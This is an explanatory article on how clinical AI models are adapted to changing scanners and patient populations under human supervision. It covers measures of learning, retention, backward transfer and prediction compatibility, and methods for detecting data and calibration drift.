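# Continuous domain adaptation of medical AI under human supervision, and its trade-off against stability

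## What it means for a clinical model to keep adapting

Continuous domain adaptation is the repeated adjustment of a machine-learning model to changes in the data it receives, while its task stays the same. In medicine, the task might be to outline the chambers of the heart on a scan or to score a mammogram for signs of cancer. The changes come from new scanners, software upgrades, different patients and revised clinical practice. Clinicians supervise the process by supplying correct answers for the model to learn from and helping decide whether an altered model may go into use. However, each adjustment can also make the model worse at something it already did well.

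### A model meets an unfamiliar scanner

A breast-screening programme in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen shows how the need to adapt a clinical model can arise. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI product on 22,673 of the programme's mammograms, taken on machines from Siemens, GE and Philips. According to an executive of the company that makes the product, its training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The product scores each examination from 0 to 100, with higher scores indicating more suspicion of cancer. The median score was 10 on Siemens images, 8 on GE images and 3 on Philips images, and a large gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the women's age, breast density and medical history.

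The gap mattered most for women with cancer. With a single cut-off of 23 for all machines, the product flagged 90.5% of cancers on both Siemens and GE images, but 65.7% on Philips images. It also raised far fewer false alarms on Philips images, because scores there were lower for women with and without cancer. A lower cut-off for Philips reduced the missed cancers from 12 to 8 out of 35. These numbers are small, and Blum and colleagues could not prove that the training data caused the gap; differences in image processing or breast positioning might have contributed. The programme and its radiologists did not know at first that a score meant something different on each machine.

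Heart imaging offers a cleaner comparison, since researchers there trained the models themselves. In *Studying Robustness of Semantic Segmentation under Domain Shift in cardiac MRI*, Full, Isensee and colleagues (2020) used the Dice score, which measures the overlap between a predicted and a reference outline from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). On Siemens scans, a model trained on Philips scans scored about 0.61, while one trained on Siemens scans scored 0.89. On Philips scans, the difference was much smaller, with the Siemens-trained model scoring 0.84 against 0.90 for the Philips-trained one. The team could not explain the asymmetry. Adding about 15 Siemens patients to the Philips training set closed most of the gap on Siemens scans.

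A change of manufacturer does not always do such harm, so a new scanner is a reason to check a model before deciding whether to retrain it. *Improving the generalizability of convolutional neural network-based segmentation on CMR images* (2019) reports that a heart model trained only on images from Siemens scanners of one magnetic field strength performed about as well on Philips images. Full and colleagues also found that heavier artificial variation of the training images, combined with a change to the network's normalisation layers, gave similar scores on machines from two manufacturers absent from training.

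### Kinds of domain shift

A domain is the set of conditions that produce the data, such as the hospital, scanner, imaging protocol and patient population. *Navigating Distribution Shifts in Medical Image Analysis* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2024) defines it mathematically as a joint probability distribution p(x, y), where x is the input, such as an image, and y is the correct output, such as a diagnosis. Domain shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model now receives. Different parts of the distribution can change.

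The inputs may change while the right answer for any given input stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. An obvious case is a change in how images look. *Continual Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (Kumari, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model trained on breast tissue under one chemical stain and then applied to the same tissue under another. A change in patient mix has a similar effect. Images of children differ markedly from images of adults, so when a hospital opens a paediatric service, its model receives inputs that may have been rare in its training data.

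Disease prevalence can also change, even if the disease itself looks the same. If a test detects 90% of people with a disease and correctly clears 90% of those without it, half of its positive results are correct in a specialist clinic where one patient in ten has the disease. In a screening population where one person in a hundred has it, only one positive result in twelve is correct. A model's estimated probabilities of disease will be too high in the new setting unless someone adjusts them.

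Concept drift, a change in the relation between findings and diagnosis, is the hardest kind of drift to detect. Kumari and colleagues cite the COVID-19 pandemic, when new knowledge altered which chest X-ray findings doctors associated with the infection. The images need not have changed, so checking the images alone would miss the shift. To detect it, someone has to compare the model's answers with current diagnoses.

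### Why a locked model can still give an unstable service

AI devices in clinics have traditionally used locked models, which give the same output for the same input and do not change with use. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the U.S. Food and Drug Administration, distinguishes two alternatives. An adaptive model changes in separate, numbered versions, so testers can examine each fixed version before it goes into use. A continuously learning model changes its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its answers, with each new case or batch, without separate releases. The paper presents the adaptive model as a possible middle ground, because a locked model may perform worse as its surroundings change and a continuously learning one may develop behaviour that nobody has evaluated.

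Locking a model fixes its parameters but not the images it receives. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) reports an example from three years of screening data from the Grampian region of Scotland. The region used five X-ray units of the same make and model, and the AI product under study received no update in that time. Yet the share of women whom the product would have recalled for further tests jumped abruptly, on different dates for different units. The cause was a software upgrade to the X-ray units, which the image files showed coincided with each jump. The product's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrade and between 23.8% and 38.6% after it. The first human reader's rate showed no comparable jump, ranging from 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and from 2.5% to 7.9% after it.

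Such differences between machines are common. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026) covers 498 machines, which is most of those in the UK breast-screening programme, and records a range of image-processing versions, settings and dose levels. The audit used information stored with the images and did not measure how these differences affect any AI product.

In these cases, the threshold often becomes less useful even though the model can still tell ill patients from healthy ones. Researchers measure that ability with the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system silently alongside routine screening at two London services in the winter of 2023–24. They had set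 its threshold using images from around 2016. The system's AUC was 0.98, the same as in the earlier retrospective test, but it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The team named several causes, including a newer model of X-ray machine, a different case mix and human readers who had become more selective. After two weeks they raised the threshold, and the system's recall rates over the following weeks were 6.7% and 10.0%.

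In *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system*, Riveira-Martin, Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2023) saw the same pattern across two manufacturers. The AUC was nearly equal, at 0.93 and 0.92, but with the same threshold the system detected 90.1% of cancers on the first machine and 81.8% on the second. Changing the threshold is a much smaller intervention than retraining. Kelly and colleagues expect it to be enough for moderate drift, but think larger changes in image acquisition may require retraining.

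### One adaptation or many

One-time domain adaptation fits a model from a source domain to a single target domain, as the heart study did with 15 additional Siemens patients. This is enough if the target doesn't change. Continuous domain adaptation deals with a sequence of targets, such as a second hospital, then a software upgrade, then a new group of patients, and it usually has to preserve performance in earlier domains. Retraining from scratch on all the old and new data is simpler, but it takes computing time, and privacy rules may prevent a developer from keeping the old patients' images.

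*Towards Continuous Domain adaptation for Healthcare* (Venkataramani, Ravishankar and Anamandra, 2018), from GE Global Research, applies the term "continuous domain adaptation" to ContextNets, a method that uses stored similar images instead of retraining. The paper also describes a wider aim of letting a model learn from doctors' corrections after installation, which it calls lifelong learning as well. Terminology still varies. Continual learning, the most common related term, is broader because it includes models that learn new diseases or entirely new tasks. Online adaptation generally means adjusting a model as each case or batch arrives. Model updating can mean anything from moving a threshold to full retraining.

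*Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses "continuous" to mean reassessment that is ongoing, repeated and prompted by defined triggers, and it explicitly neither assumes nor advocates real-time learning at the bedside. One practical obstacle to real-time learning is that a model would often have to learn from provisional answers, because the correct ones may not be known at the time. A cancer that screening missed may be found only years later, which is why Kelly and colleagues allowed 39 months of follow-up in the retrospective part of their study.

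### Plasticity, and two senses of stability

Plasticity is a model's ability to learn from new data, and stability is the preservation of its earlier behaviour. They conflict because new and old learning share the same parameters. Training adjusts those parameters to reduce errors on the current data, and if all of that data comes from a new scanner, training does not penalise new errors on images from the old one. Catastrophic forgetting is a marked loss of accuracy on earlier data after training on new data.

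Holding most of a model's parameters fixed limits forgetting but can also keep the model from adapting well to new data. Burgon and colleagues simulated a gradual change from one patient population to another and allowed only the final layer of an X-ray classifier to learn. Its accuracy on earlier data stayed roughly steady, but its accuracy on current data declined step by step. They argue that the right balance between plasticity and stability depends on how a developer updates the model. Rare updates on large and varied datasets can favour plasticity, while frequent updates risk fitting the model to each small change in the population.

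Stability has two senses. The first is that the model remains as accurate on earlier data, such as the old scanner's images, after an update. The second is that it gives the same patients the same answers. A model can have the first without the second. Suppose it answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 900 of 1,000 old cases both before and after an update. Its accuracy is unchanged, but if the 100 errors before the update and the 100 after it concern different patients, 200 patients now have a different answer.

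A newer version of a commercial mammography product was more accurate overall than the older one but gave some cancers lower scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. For screen-detected cancers, the newer version had an AUC of 0.976, against 0.949 for the older one. Of 200 interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds, the older version gave its highest score to 90 and the newer version to 89, but 24 cancers had lost the highest score and 23 others had gained it. Eleven of the 737 screen-detected cancers also lost it, including three that both radiologists had found at least moderately suspicious. The newer version had a redesigned algorithm and more training data, so a modest local update might well change fewer scores.

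Both senses of stability matter to a clinician who has learned when to trust a model. If accuracy on earlier data falls, patients on the older scanner get worse care, and the hospital-wide average may not show it. A radiologist may also have learned over a year that the model is dependable on one sort of lesion and raises needless alarms on another. If an update changes the model's answers, that experience may no longer apply, even if the new version is better on average. Changed answers also make follow-up less reliable. If one version outlines a tumour in March and another outlines it in September, part of the apparent growth may come from the software. Some answers should still change, because a model that always gives the same answers keeps all its old mistakes.

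### The update cycle and the people in it

Adapting a clinical model is a cycle that starts when someone notices a change in the images, the patients or the model's results. Experts then label a set of recent cases with the correct answers, and developers use these labels to update the model. They test the updated model on new and earlier cases, release it if it passes, and monitor its performance in use, which is also how the next change is noticed. Some cycles don't involve retraining. For example, the London team monitored recall rates, reset a threshold and then resumed monitoring.

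People label cases in this cycle, for instance by outlining a heart chamber or recording a biopsy-confirmed diagnosis. They also correct outputs in daily care by redrawing a faulty outline or overruling a score, which protects the patient whether or not the model ever learns from the correction. They approve releases too. That decision can involve the manufacturer, the hospital and a regulator, and in some countries the regulator may authorise planned changes in advance. Lee and colleagues point out that with so many parties in control, it becomes hard to assign responsibility for a model that changes after approval.

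The fourth job is to stop or reverse an update. A hospital can return to an earlier version if somebody has kept it. This is straightforward with numbered releases but much harder with a model that changes after every case. Going back restores the old parameters, but the hospital still has the new scanner, and the old version may be the one that failed on it. The remaining choice may then be to switch the model off for that machine. Blum and colleagues write of their Swiss programme that the AI should not run on a device if setting a separate threshold does not restore performance.

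## Measuring adaptation and stability

Developers usually report one score for each version of a model, measured on test data from that time. When a hospital's scanners or patients change, the test data have to change too, or the score would describe patients the hospital no longer sees. A higher score may then mean that the model improved or that the new test cases are easier, and a model that improved may score the same if the new cases are harder. Because the score is an average, it also doesn't show which patients received a different answer from the new version.

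Testing every version on one fixed dataset would remove the first ambiguity but could lead developers to fit the model to that dataset. *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices*, a research page of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration, warns of this risk. In simulations with a fairly small test set, the measured AUC rose well above the true AUC in the population the test cases came from. Thresholdout, a method that restricts access to the test data, reduced this bias but made the estimates less certain.

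### Learning, potential and retention

Burgon and colleagues propose testing the old and new versions on both the old and new data. Let S(M, D) be the performance of model M on test dataset D, by any suitable measure, such as the AUC or the Dice score. M₀ is the old version and D₀ its test data, while M₁ is the new version and D₁ the current test data. Two of their three measures are then simple differences:

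learning = S(M₁, D₁) − S(M₀, D₁)

potential = S(M₀, D₀) − S(M₀, D₁)

Learning is the new version's score minus the old version's score, both on the new data. Potential is the drop in the old version's score from the old data to the new, or what the hospital would have lost by not updating. It is negative if the new data are easier. Subtracting potential from learning cancels S(M₀, D₁), the old version's score on the new data, and leaves S(M₁, D₁) − S(M₀, D₀), the change in the reported score.

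Suppose two versions of a model have these AUCs:

| | Last year's test data | This year's test data |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| New version | 0.82 | 0.86 |

On this year's data, the update raised the AUC from 0.80 to 0.86, so learning is 0.86 − 0.80 = 0.06. Potential is 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05, the amount the AUC would have fallen without the update. The developer would report only the rise from 0.85 to 0.86, a gain of 0.01 that looks too small to justify a release. If the old version had scored 0.86 on this year's data, the reported gain would still have been 0.01, but learning would have been zero and the whole gain would have come from easier cases.

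Retention, the third measure, is the new version's performance on earlier test data. With only one earlier dataset, as here, it is 0.82. With several, it is a weighted average:

retention = Σ w(v) × S(M(V), D(v)), for v = 0 to V − 1

V is the current version number, and v is the number of each earlier dataset. The weight w(v) is proportional to e^(−λ(V − 1 − v)), so older datasets count for less, and the weights add up to 1. Burgon and colleagues set the decay constant λ to 0.5. With four earlier datasets, the newest has a weight of about 46% and the oldest about 10%. If an update reduced the AUC on the oldest dataset by 0.20, retention would fall by only 0.02.

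Giving older data less weight may be reasonable if the hospital scrapped the oldest scanner years ago, but not if one clinic still uses it. Someone therefore has to choose the decay constant, and a developer who chose it after seeing the results could make forgetting look smaller. Retention also measures performance at one point in time, so a value of 0.82 shows a loss only when compared with the 0.85 that the old version scored on the same data.

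These measures require a developer to keep old versions and old test sets. *VIGILANT*, a toolkit from the FDA's DIDSR division, takes the performance of every version on every dataset as input. With one dataset per version, that means nine results for three versions and a hundred for ten.

### Three simulated shifts

Burgon and colleagues tried the measures on a chest X-ray classifier built on ResNet-18, a fairly small image-recognition network. They defined populations by the image archive that supplied the X-rays and the type of X-ray equipment. Each simulation applied four updates to an initial model. Every step used 1,050 patients for training, 150 for tuning and 300 for testing, and half of each group had the disease. The team ran each simulation 25 times and averaged the results.

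In the first simulation, one population gradually replaced another. The AUC and retention stayed fairly steady. Potential was highest at the first update, when the new population appeared. Learning closely tracked potential, so the model regained about as much as it would otherwise have lost. Each dataset kept some patients from the one before, so the model kept training on part of the older population, which probably helped.

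The second simulation repeated this shift in the model that could update only its final layer. The new measures showed that learning fell short of potential at every update while retention held, so the AUC on current data declined because the model was failing to learn rather than forgetting. The developers could not have distinguished these two causes from the AUC alone.

The third simulation moved faster, through three populations. The AUC rose overall, but unevenly. Learning and potential jumped at the first and third updates, when a new population arrived, and dropped at the second and fourth. The AUC peaked at the second update, when potential was lowest, which suggests that the test cases had become easier. At the third update, the AUC fell while retention rose, so a developer who looked only at the AUC might have rejected an update that improved performance on earlier patients.

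The shifts were artificial, with equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients at every step. In a hospital, disease rates may change along with the equipment. A change in disease rates can worsen a model's calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, without changing the AUC. A developer could also use calibration error to compute learning and potential, since the formulas work with any measure of performance.

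A hospital also makes each update only once, not 25 times. With 150 diseased and 150 healthy test patients, an AUC of 0.85 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.04 by the standard formula, so a reported gain of 0.01 could easily be due to chance. Learning is somewhat more dependable than the reported gain because it compares two versions on the same patients, which cancels part of the chance error. Potential lacks this advantage because it compares different groups of patients.

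### Backward transfer

Most research on continual learning measures stability by backward transfer, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, defined for a model that learns a series of tasks. For domains, the calculation is the same. A developer takes the final model's accuracy on each earlier domain, subtracts the accuracy the model had just after training on that domain, and averages the differences:

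backward transfer = average of S(M(T), D(i)) − S(M(i), D(i)), for i = 1 to T − 1

T is the number of domains. In the worked example, backward transfer is 0.82 − 0.85 = −0.03. A large negative value indicates catastrophic forgetting, and a positive value means later training improved performance on earlier data.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested the measure on 20 sets of handwritten digits, each rotated by a different angle. This resembles domain shift, because the images change while the task of naming the digit does not. A network trained on the sets in order had a backward transfer of −0.08 after one pass through each set and −0.40 after five, so more training on each new set made the forgetting worse. A backward transfer of zero does not show that a model is good, however. Separate small networks, one for each angle, forgot nothing, but their average accuracy after one pass was only 0.56,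 against 0.83 for a single network trained on all the angles mixed together.

The average can also hide a serious loss. The made-up example that accompanies DIDSR's toolkit has three versions with reported scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9. But the third version scores 0.3 on the first dataset, down from the first version's 0.6, and 0.8 on the second dataset, up from 0.6. The changes are −0.3 and +0.2, so backward transfer, their average, is only −0.05. If the first dataset came from a hospital that still uses the model, the gain on the second would not help that hospital's patients. Kumari and colleagues describe a variant that calculates backward transfer after every update, not just at the end, which would catch a loss that later training repairs. With either measure, each domain still in use also needs a separate result.

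### Changed answers for the same patients

In the earlier example, two versions are each right about 900 of 1,000 patients but share no errors. The second version is therefore wrong about 100 patients whom the first got right, and keeps 800 of the 900 earlier correct answers. If the errors were statistically independent, the versions would share about 10 errors, and about 90 patients would lose a correct answer.

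*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines a negative flip as a case that the old version of a model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all cases that flip this way. A related measure, backwards trust compatibility, is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. For example, suppose two versions each get 900 of 1,000 cases right and share no errors. The negative flip rate is then 100 out of 1,000, or 10%, and backwards trust compatibility is 800 out of 900, or 89%. Neither measure counts the errors that an update corrects, so they don't penalise a model for getting better.

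*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) examines how updating a model affects a user who has learned where it fails. In a hypothetical case, the old version is wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients, all of them with metal implants. A radiologist who has noticed this reads implant patients' images without the model and gets them right, so together they are right about all 1,000 patients. The new version makes only 70 errors, but they are all on patients without implants, where the radiologist has learned to accept the model's answers. The model's accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, but the accuracy of the radiologist and model together falls from 100% to 93% until the radiologist notices the new errors.

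The example is invented, but Bansal and colleagues showed that an update that makes an AI system more accurate can make the human and AI together perform worse. They then examined updates on three high-stakes classification tasks, including predicting deaths in hospital, and found that ordinary learning algorithms did not produce compatible updates. Penalizing new errors in the training objective made updates more compatible, with a trade-off against accuracy that developers could adjust.

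Backwards trust compatibility requires a threshold that turns a risk score into a yes or no. Many clinical models have no single threshold, because staff use the scores to decide whom to see first. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) gives an example of two model versions that both rank every patient perfectly. Their compatibility can be anything from 50% to 100%, depending on the threshold for the new version.

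Their alternative looks at pairs of patients, one who had the outcome and one who did not. Rank-based compatibility is the share of pairs ordered correctly by the old version that the new version also orders correctly. For an update that does not lower an AUC already above 0.5, it cannot be less than:

(old AUC + new AUC − 1) ÷ old AUC

With the AUCs of 0.80 and 0.86 from the worked example, this minimum is 0.825. The new version could therefore reverse up to 17.5% of the pairs that the old one ordered correctly, even though its AUC is 0.06 higher on the same data.

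Real updates tend to exceed the minimum compatibility. Ötles and colleagues used intensive-care records of 8,577 patients to predict death in hospital. They trained an old version of the model on a small part of the data and new versions on a larger part, and repeated this 40 times. With ordinary training, the updates they selected had an average compatibility of 0.947, so they reversed about one in 19 of the pairs that the old version had ordered correctly. Training that also rewarded compatibility raised this average to 0.966, with no statistically significant loss of AUC. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows what value counts as good, and they did not study how clinicians react to reversed pairs. They suggest using the threshold-based measure for alerts, such as a sepsis warning, and the rank-based measure for tools that help staff set priorities.

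### Patients who drop off the list

A single compatibility figure can still hide which patients an update affects. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) examined an update that adds laboratory results to an emergency department model. The update changes the model's inputs rather than adapting it to a new domain, but any update that favours one group of patients could cause the same kind of harm. The researchers used 78,475 visits to one hospital and predicted who would need admission three hours after arrival, when 83% of patients had laboratory results. To separate the effect of the new data from that of retraining, they compared the updated model with one retrained on the old inputs.

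The update had a higher AUC than the retrained model, 0.802 against 0.767. When each model flagged the 20% of visits with the highest scores, the update flagged 38.4% of all admitted patients and the retrained model flagged 35.9%. Among admitted patients without laboratory results, however, the share flagged fell from 18.8% to 4.2%. At a second hospital, it fell from 22.6% to 4.9%.

At the first hospital, 22.7% of patients without laboratory results needed admission. The retrained model predicted 33.9% on average and the update 26.7%, so both overestimated the risk, though the update was closer. But the update had learned to treat missing tests as a sign of lower risk, which moved seriously ill patients without tests down the list along with the rest. For each admitted patient without tests who dropped off the list, the update added about three admitted patients with tests. Siddappa and colleagues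 leave open the clinical and ethical question of whether this exchange is acceptable.

Preserving the order of pairs did not solve the problem. One variant kept the old model unchanged and added only a term for laboratory results. Patients without tests stayed in the same order relative to one another, but patients with tests moved past them, so only 7.3% of the admitted patients without tests made the list. Separate thresholds for the two groups brought this share back to 18.7% and kept the overall figure at 38.1%. For Black patients without tests, the share on the list was still lower than after ordinary retraining, at 11.7% against 14.2%. These results come from past records, and no clinician worked from the lists.

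The team also measured the share of wrongly ordered pairs that an update corrects. This measure is needed alongside compatibility because a new version that copied the old one would have a perfect compatibility score of 1 but correct nothing.

### Retraining a model for children with diabetes

Some changes in a model's answers after retraining have little to do with new knowledge. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) studied how repeated retraining affects predictions for young people with type 1 diabetes. They used four public U.S. datasets with about 11,300 weekly observations of 496 participants under 20 who wore continuous glucose monitors. A logistic regression model predicted whether a week would be high-risk, meaning more than three episodes of glucose above 250 mg/dL lasting at least three hours.

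The researchers divided each dataset into six chronological batches, with each participant in only one batch. They compared four policies: never retraining, retraining on the latest batch alone, retraining on a random, roughly batch-sized subset of all past data, and retraining on all past data. They tested each model on the next batch, to reflect what a hospital would experience, and on a fixed group of held-out patients, to control for changes in case difficulty.

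The table gives averages. The detection gap is the difference between two groups in the share of high-risk weeks that the model caught. Arbitrariness reflects how much predictions depend on which patients happened to be in the training sample. The team estimated it by retraining on resampled data and checking whether the predictions agreed. Ranges cover separate analyses by sex, age, caregivers' education and household income.

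| Retraining policy | AUC | Detection gap by age | Detection gap by sex | Arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59–0.62 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.10–0.11 |
| Latest batch | 0.60–0.61 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Random subset of past data | 0.64–0.65 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.09–0.10 |
| All past data | 0.64–0.65 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.07–0.08 |

Retraining on the latest batch worked almost no better than leaving the model unchanged. The random subset did better with about the same amount of data, probably because its patients came from a longer period. Using all past data gave no higher AUC than the subset but made the predictions less arbitrary, which AUC does not measure. Bilionis and colleagues conclude that retraining on the latest batch consistently widened the gaps between groups. Their averages support this for age but not for sex, where retraining on the latest batch had the smallest detection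 gap of the four policies.

Up to 7% of predictions flipped from one version to the next. The team counted a participant's predictions as unstable if more than 20% of them flipped during retraining. Predictions were unstable for 5.4% of participants from lower-income households and 3.6% from higher-income ones, for 4.2% of older and 1.3% of younger participants, and for 5.2% of girls and 4.2% of boys. With 496 participants, the difference between girls and boys amounts to only a few children. The wider pattern is more persuasive than any single comparison, since the less stable groups were often the same across datasets and the difference did not always show up in the overall AUC.

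The researchers also looked at families of models with nearly the best achievable performance and found that two such models disagreed, on average, on roughly 20% to 32% of predictions. The low AUC of about 0.65 helps explain this disagreement, because a weak model leaves many patients near the border between high and low risk. A stronger model's predictions might well flip less often.

One possible safeguard is to withhold predictions for patients who differ too much from those in the training data and leave these cases to a clinician. In the diabetes study, this generally improved performance on the remaining cases, and in several datasets it identified many of the patients whose predictions were unstable. But the model withheld more than 10% of weekly predictions for 8.4% of participants from lower-income households, compared with 5.3% of those from higher-income households.

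## Deciding when a model needs to adapt

Developers can measure what an update gains and loses only after someone has decided to make one. Until then, a hospital has only the current model and limited evidence about whether it still works. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024) point out in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* that hospitals have long relied on user complaints. Complaints can reveal unexpected problems, such as a prediction that now arrives too late in the working day to be useful. But by the time clinicians notice a fault, it may have affected patients, and the clinicians may stop trusting the model. The paper recommends relying on complaints as a last resort, after triggers that work earlier.

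### What can prompt an update

The earliest trigger for adapting a model is a known change. If a hospital orders a new scanner or a laboratory adopts new codes, staff can test the model before patients depend on it. They need to know which models are in use and what data each one receives, since one software upgrade may affect several models. They will miss any change that nobody connects with the model, as happened when an upgrade to X-ray units in Grampian sharply raised an AI product's recall rate. Even when staff expect a change, they may have to wait for enough images from the new scanner before they can correct the model.

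A monitor can detect a shift in the inputs or in the model's answers without confirmed diagnoses. It might compare this month's X-rays with last year's, or track the share of women whom a mammography product would recall. CASA, a method for adapting to new scanners, looks for new image styles to choose scans for experts to label. Detection can take days at a busy hospital and months at a small one. This trigger can miss concept drift and can raise an alarm over a harmless change.

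A fall in measured performance is more direct evidence of harm. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, express the trigger as a simple rule:

raise an alarm if: score on recent cases < score at validation − δ

The tolerance δ is the loss of performance that the hospital will accept. A smaller δ brings real alarms sooner but causes more false ones. The rule misses any harm that the chosen score doesn't measure, such as a loss of calibration if the score is the AUC. It also can't raise an alarm until the outcomes are known.

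With a fixed schedule, developers update the model at set intervals whether or not anything has changed. If they update it once a year, a sudden fault will last six months on average before the next update. The right interval is hard to choose in advance. Guan and colleagues describe a study of 1.83 million hospital discharge records from Maryland, in which models that predicted deaths in hospital stayed effective for over a year and then gradually declined.

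Updating a model that has not drifted can make it slightly worse. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* (2023) simulated patients whose rate of events stayed constant. Every updating method left the model less well calibrated than no updating did, probably because each update fitted some of the chance variation in its sample.

### Why true outcomes arrive late

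The wait for a definitive diagnosis, which Lee and colleagues call "ground truth lag", depends on the task. A prediction of death within 30 days of admission takes at least a month to check, while a missed cancer can take years to come to light. Waiting does not help with other tasks, such as outlining a heart chamber, where an expert has to draw the correct outline. An outcome can also be misleading, for instance if the model's warning led doctors to prevent the event it predicted.

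Hospitals can reduce the delay by having experts label a small sample, but the sample has to match the current patients. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a hospital where the ratio of men to women reverses. Suppose a triage model raises false alarms for 8% of men and 20% of women. In a sample of 90 men and 10 women, the overall rate is 9.2%. If nine in ten patients are now women, the hospital's rate rises to 18.8%, but a reviewer who keeps sampling 90 men and 10 women will still find 9.2%.

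Software can label far more cases by reading radiologists' reports, but a change in the patients may affect this software as well as the model. Kore and colleagues mention research that found more negative language in the notes of obese patients. If a hospital begins to see more obese patients, the automatic labels could become less accurate and hide a real change in the model's performance.

### An input-based detector for chest X-rays

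Kore and colleagues tested detectors that need no labels on 239,235 chest X-rays, taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. Their main detector compares an older batch of images with a newer one. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them, reduces each X-ray to 512 numbers. The diagnostic model adds its estimated probabilities for 14 findings, such as pneumonia, which brings the summary of each X-ray to 526 numbers.

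Next, the detector calculates the maximum mean discrepancy between the two batches. This distance is large if images resemble others in their own batch more than they resemble images in the other batch. To see whether chance could explain the distance, the detector repeatedly shuffles the images between the batches and recalculates it. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a distance as large as the original, the detector raises an alarm.

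COVID-19 provided a natural test. The researchers sampled 500 images from each of two periods, normally 30 days long and 30 days apart, and moved both periods forward. The detector registered the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay, while the diagnostic model's average AUC remained fairly stable. This is good evidence that AUC can stay stable despite an obvious change in patients, but weaker evidence that the change was harmless. COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings, so the AUC could not measure whether the model recognised the new disease. Software also extracted the labels from the radiology reports.

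A shift in inputs need not harm accuracy if the model handles the new inputs well. For example, if a hospital starts to see more young adults, a model that learned from enough young adults will read their X-rays as accurately as before. Kore and colleagues simulated such shifts by adding patients of one kind to the newer batch, and average performance was stable in most tests. When they added patients from one hospital site, average scores changed by less than 3%, although scores for individual findings changed more.

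In the same experiments, the detector was less sensitive to some changes in the patient population than to others. With 4,000 images in each batch, it detected a change when extra patients aged 18 to 35 made up 5% of the newer batch, but extra patients over 65 had to make up 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference between the age groups. Extra men had to make up 40%, and with only 500 images per batch the detector missed even an increase of 50%. A small hospital could take months to collect 4,000 X-rays. Testing more often also raises the chance of a false alarm. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate that runs every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the tests are independent.

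Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, examined whether such alarms correspond to harm. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, noise and changes in brightness, and gave them to two public diagnostic models. A detector that monitored a compressed version of each model's internal representation raised an alarm in 97% of cases, while one that monitored only the outputs did so in 52%. Kore and colleagues, however, had found the outputs nearly as informative as images and outputs combined. The type of shift may explain the difference, since Kore and colleagues changed the mix of patients and Badea and colleagues changed the images.

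Badea and colleagues then altered the models' internal numbers only in directions that don't affect the final layer's output. All 18 outputs stayed the same to about 13 decimal places, so no patient's result could change. The internal detector still raised an alarm in all six of these tests, while the output detector raised none. An alarm can therefore correctly signal a statistical change that doesn't matter clinically.

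Whether a detector can predict harm depends on the kind of harm. The team measured the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, where lower is better. The shift in the model's average probabilities predicted how much this score worsened, with a typical error of 0.007. This was about half the error of a baseline that assumed the average harm seen in other tests. The internal detector predicted losses in AUC better. The alterations were artificial, and both models had AUCs below the researchers' minimum of 0.75. Two further models with AUCs of about 0.77 showed the same split between internal and output alarms.

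### Calibration drift and an outcome-based detector

*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017) examines what can happen when developers leave hospital risk models unchanged. The researchers used admissions to U.S. Veterans Affairs hospitals from 2003 to build seven models, each with a different statistical method. The models predicted which patients would suffer acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, while in hospital. The researchers then tested every model on nine later years of admissions.

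*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes seven models of kidney injury that kept their ability to rank patients, with AUCs of around 0.75, but overpredicted risk as the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. The overprediction grew over time in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network. A fixed updating schedule that suits one method could therefore be too slow or too frequent for another. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) reports that models of death within 30 days of admission also lost calibration while keeping their ability to rank patients.

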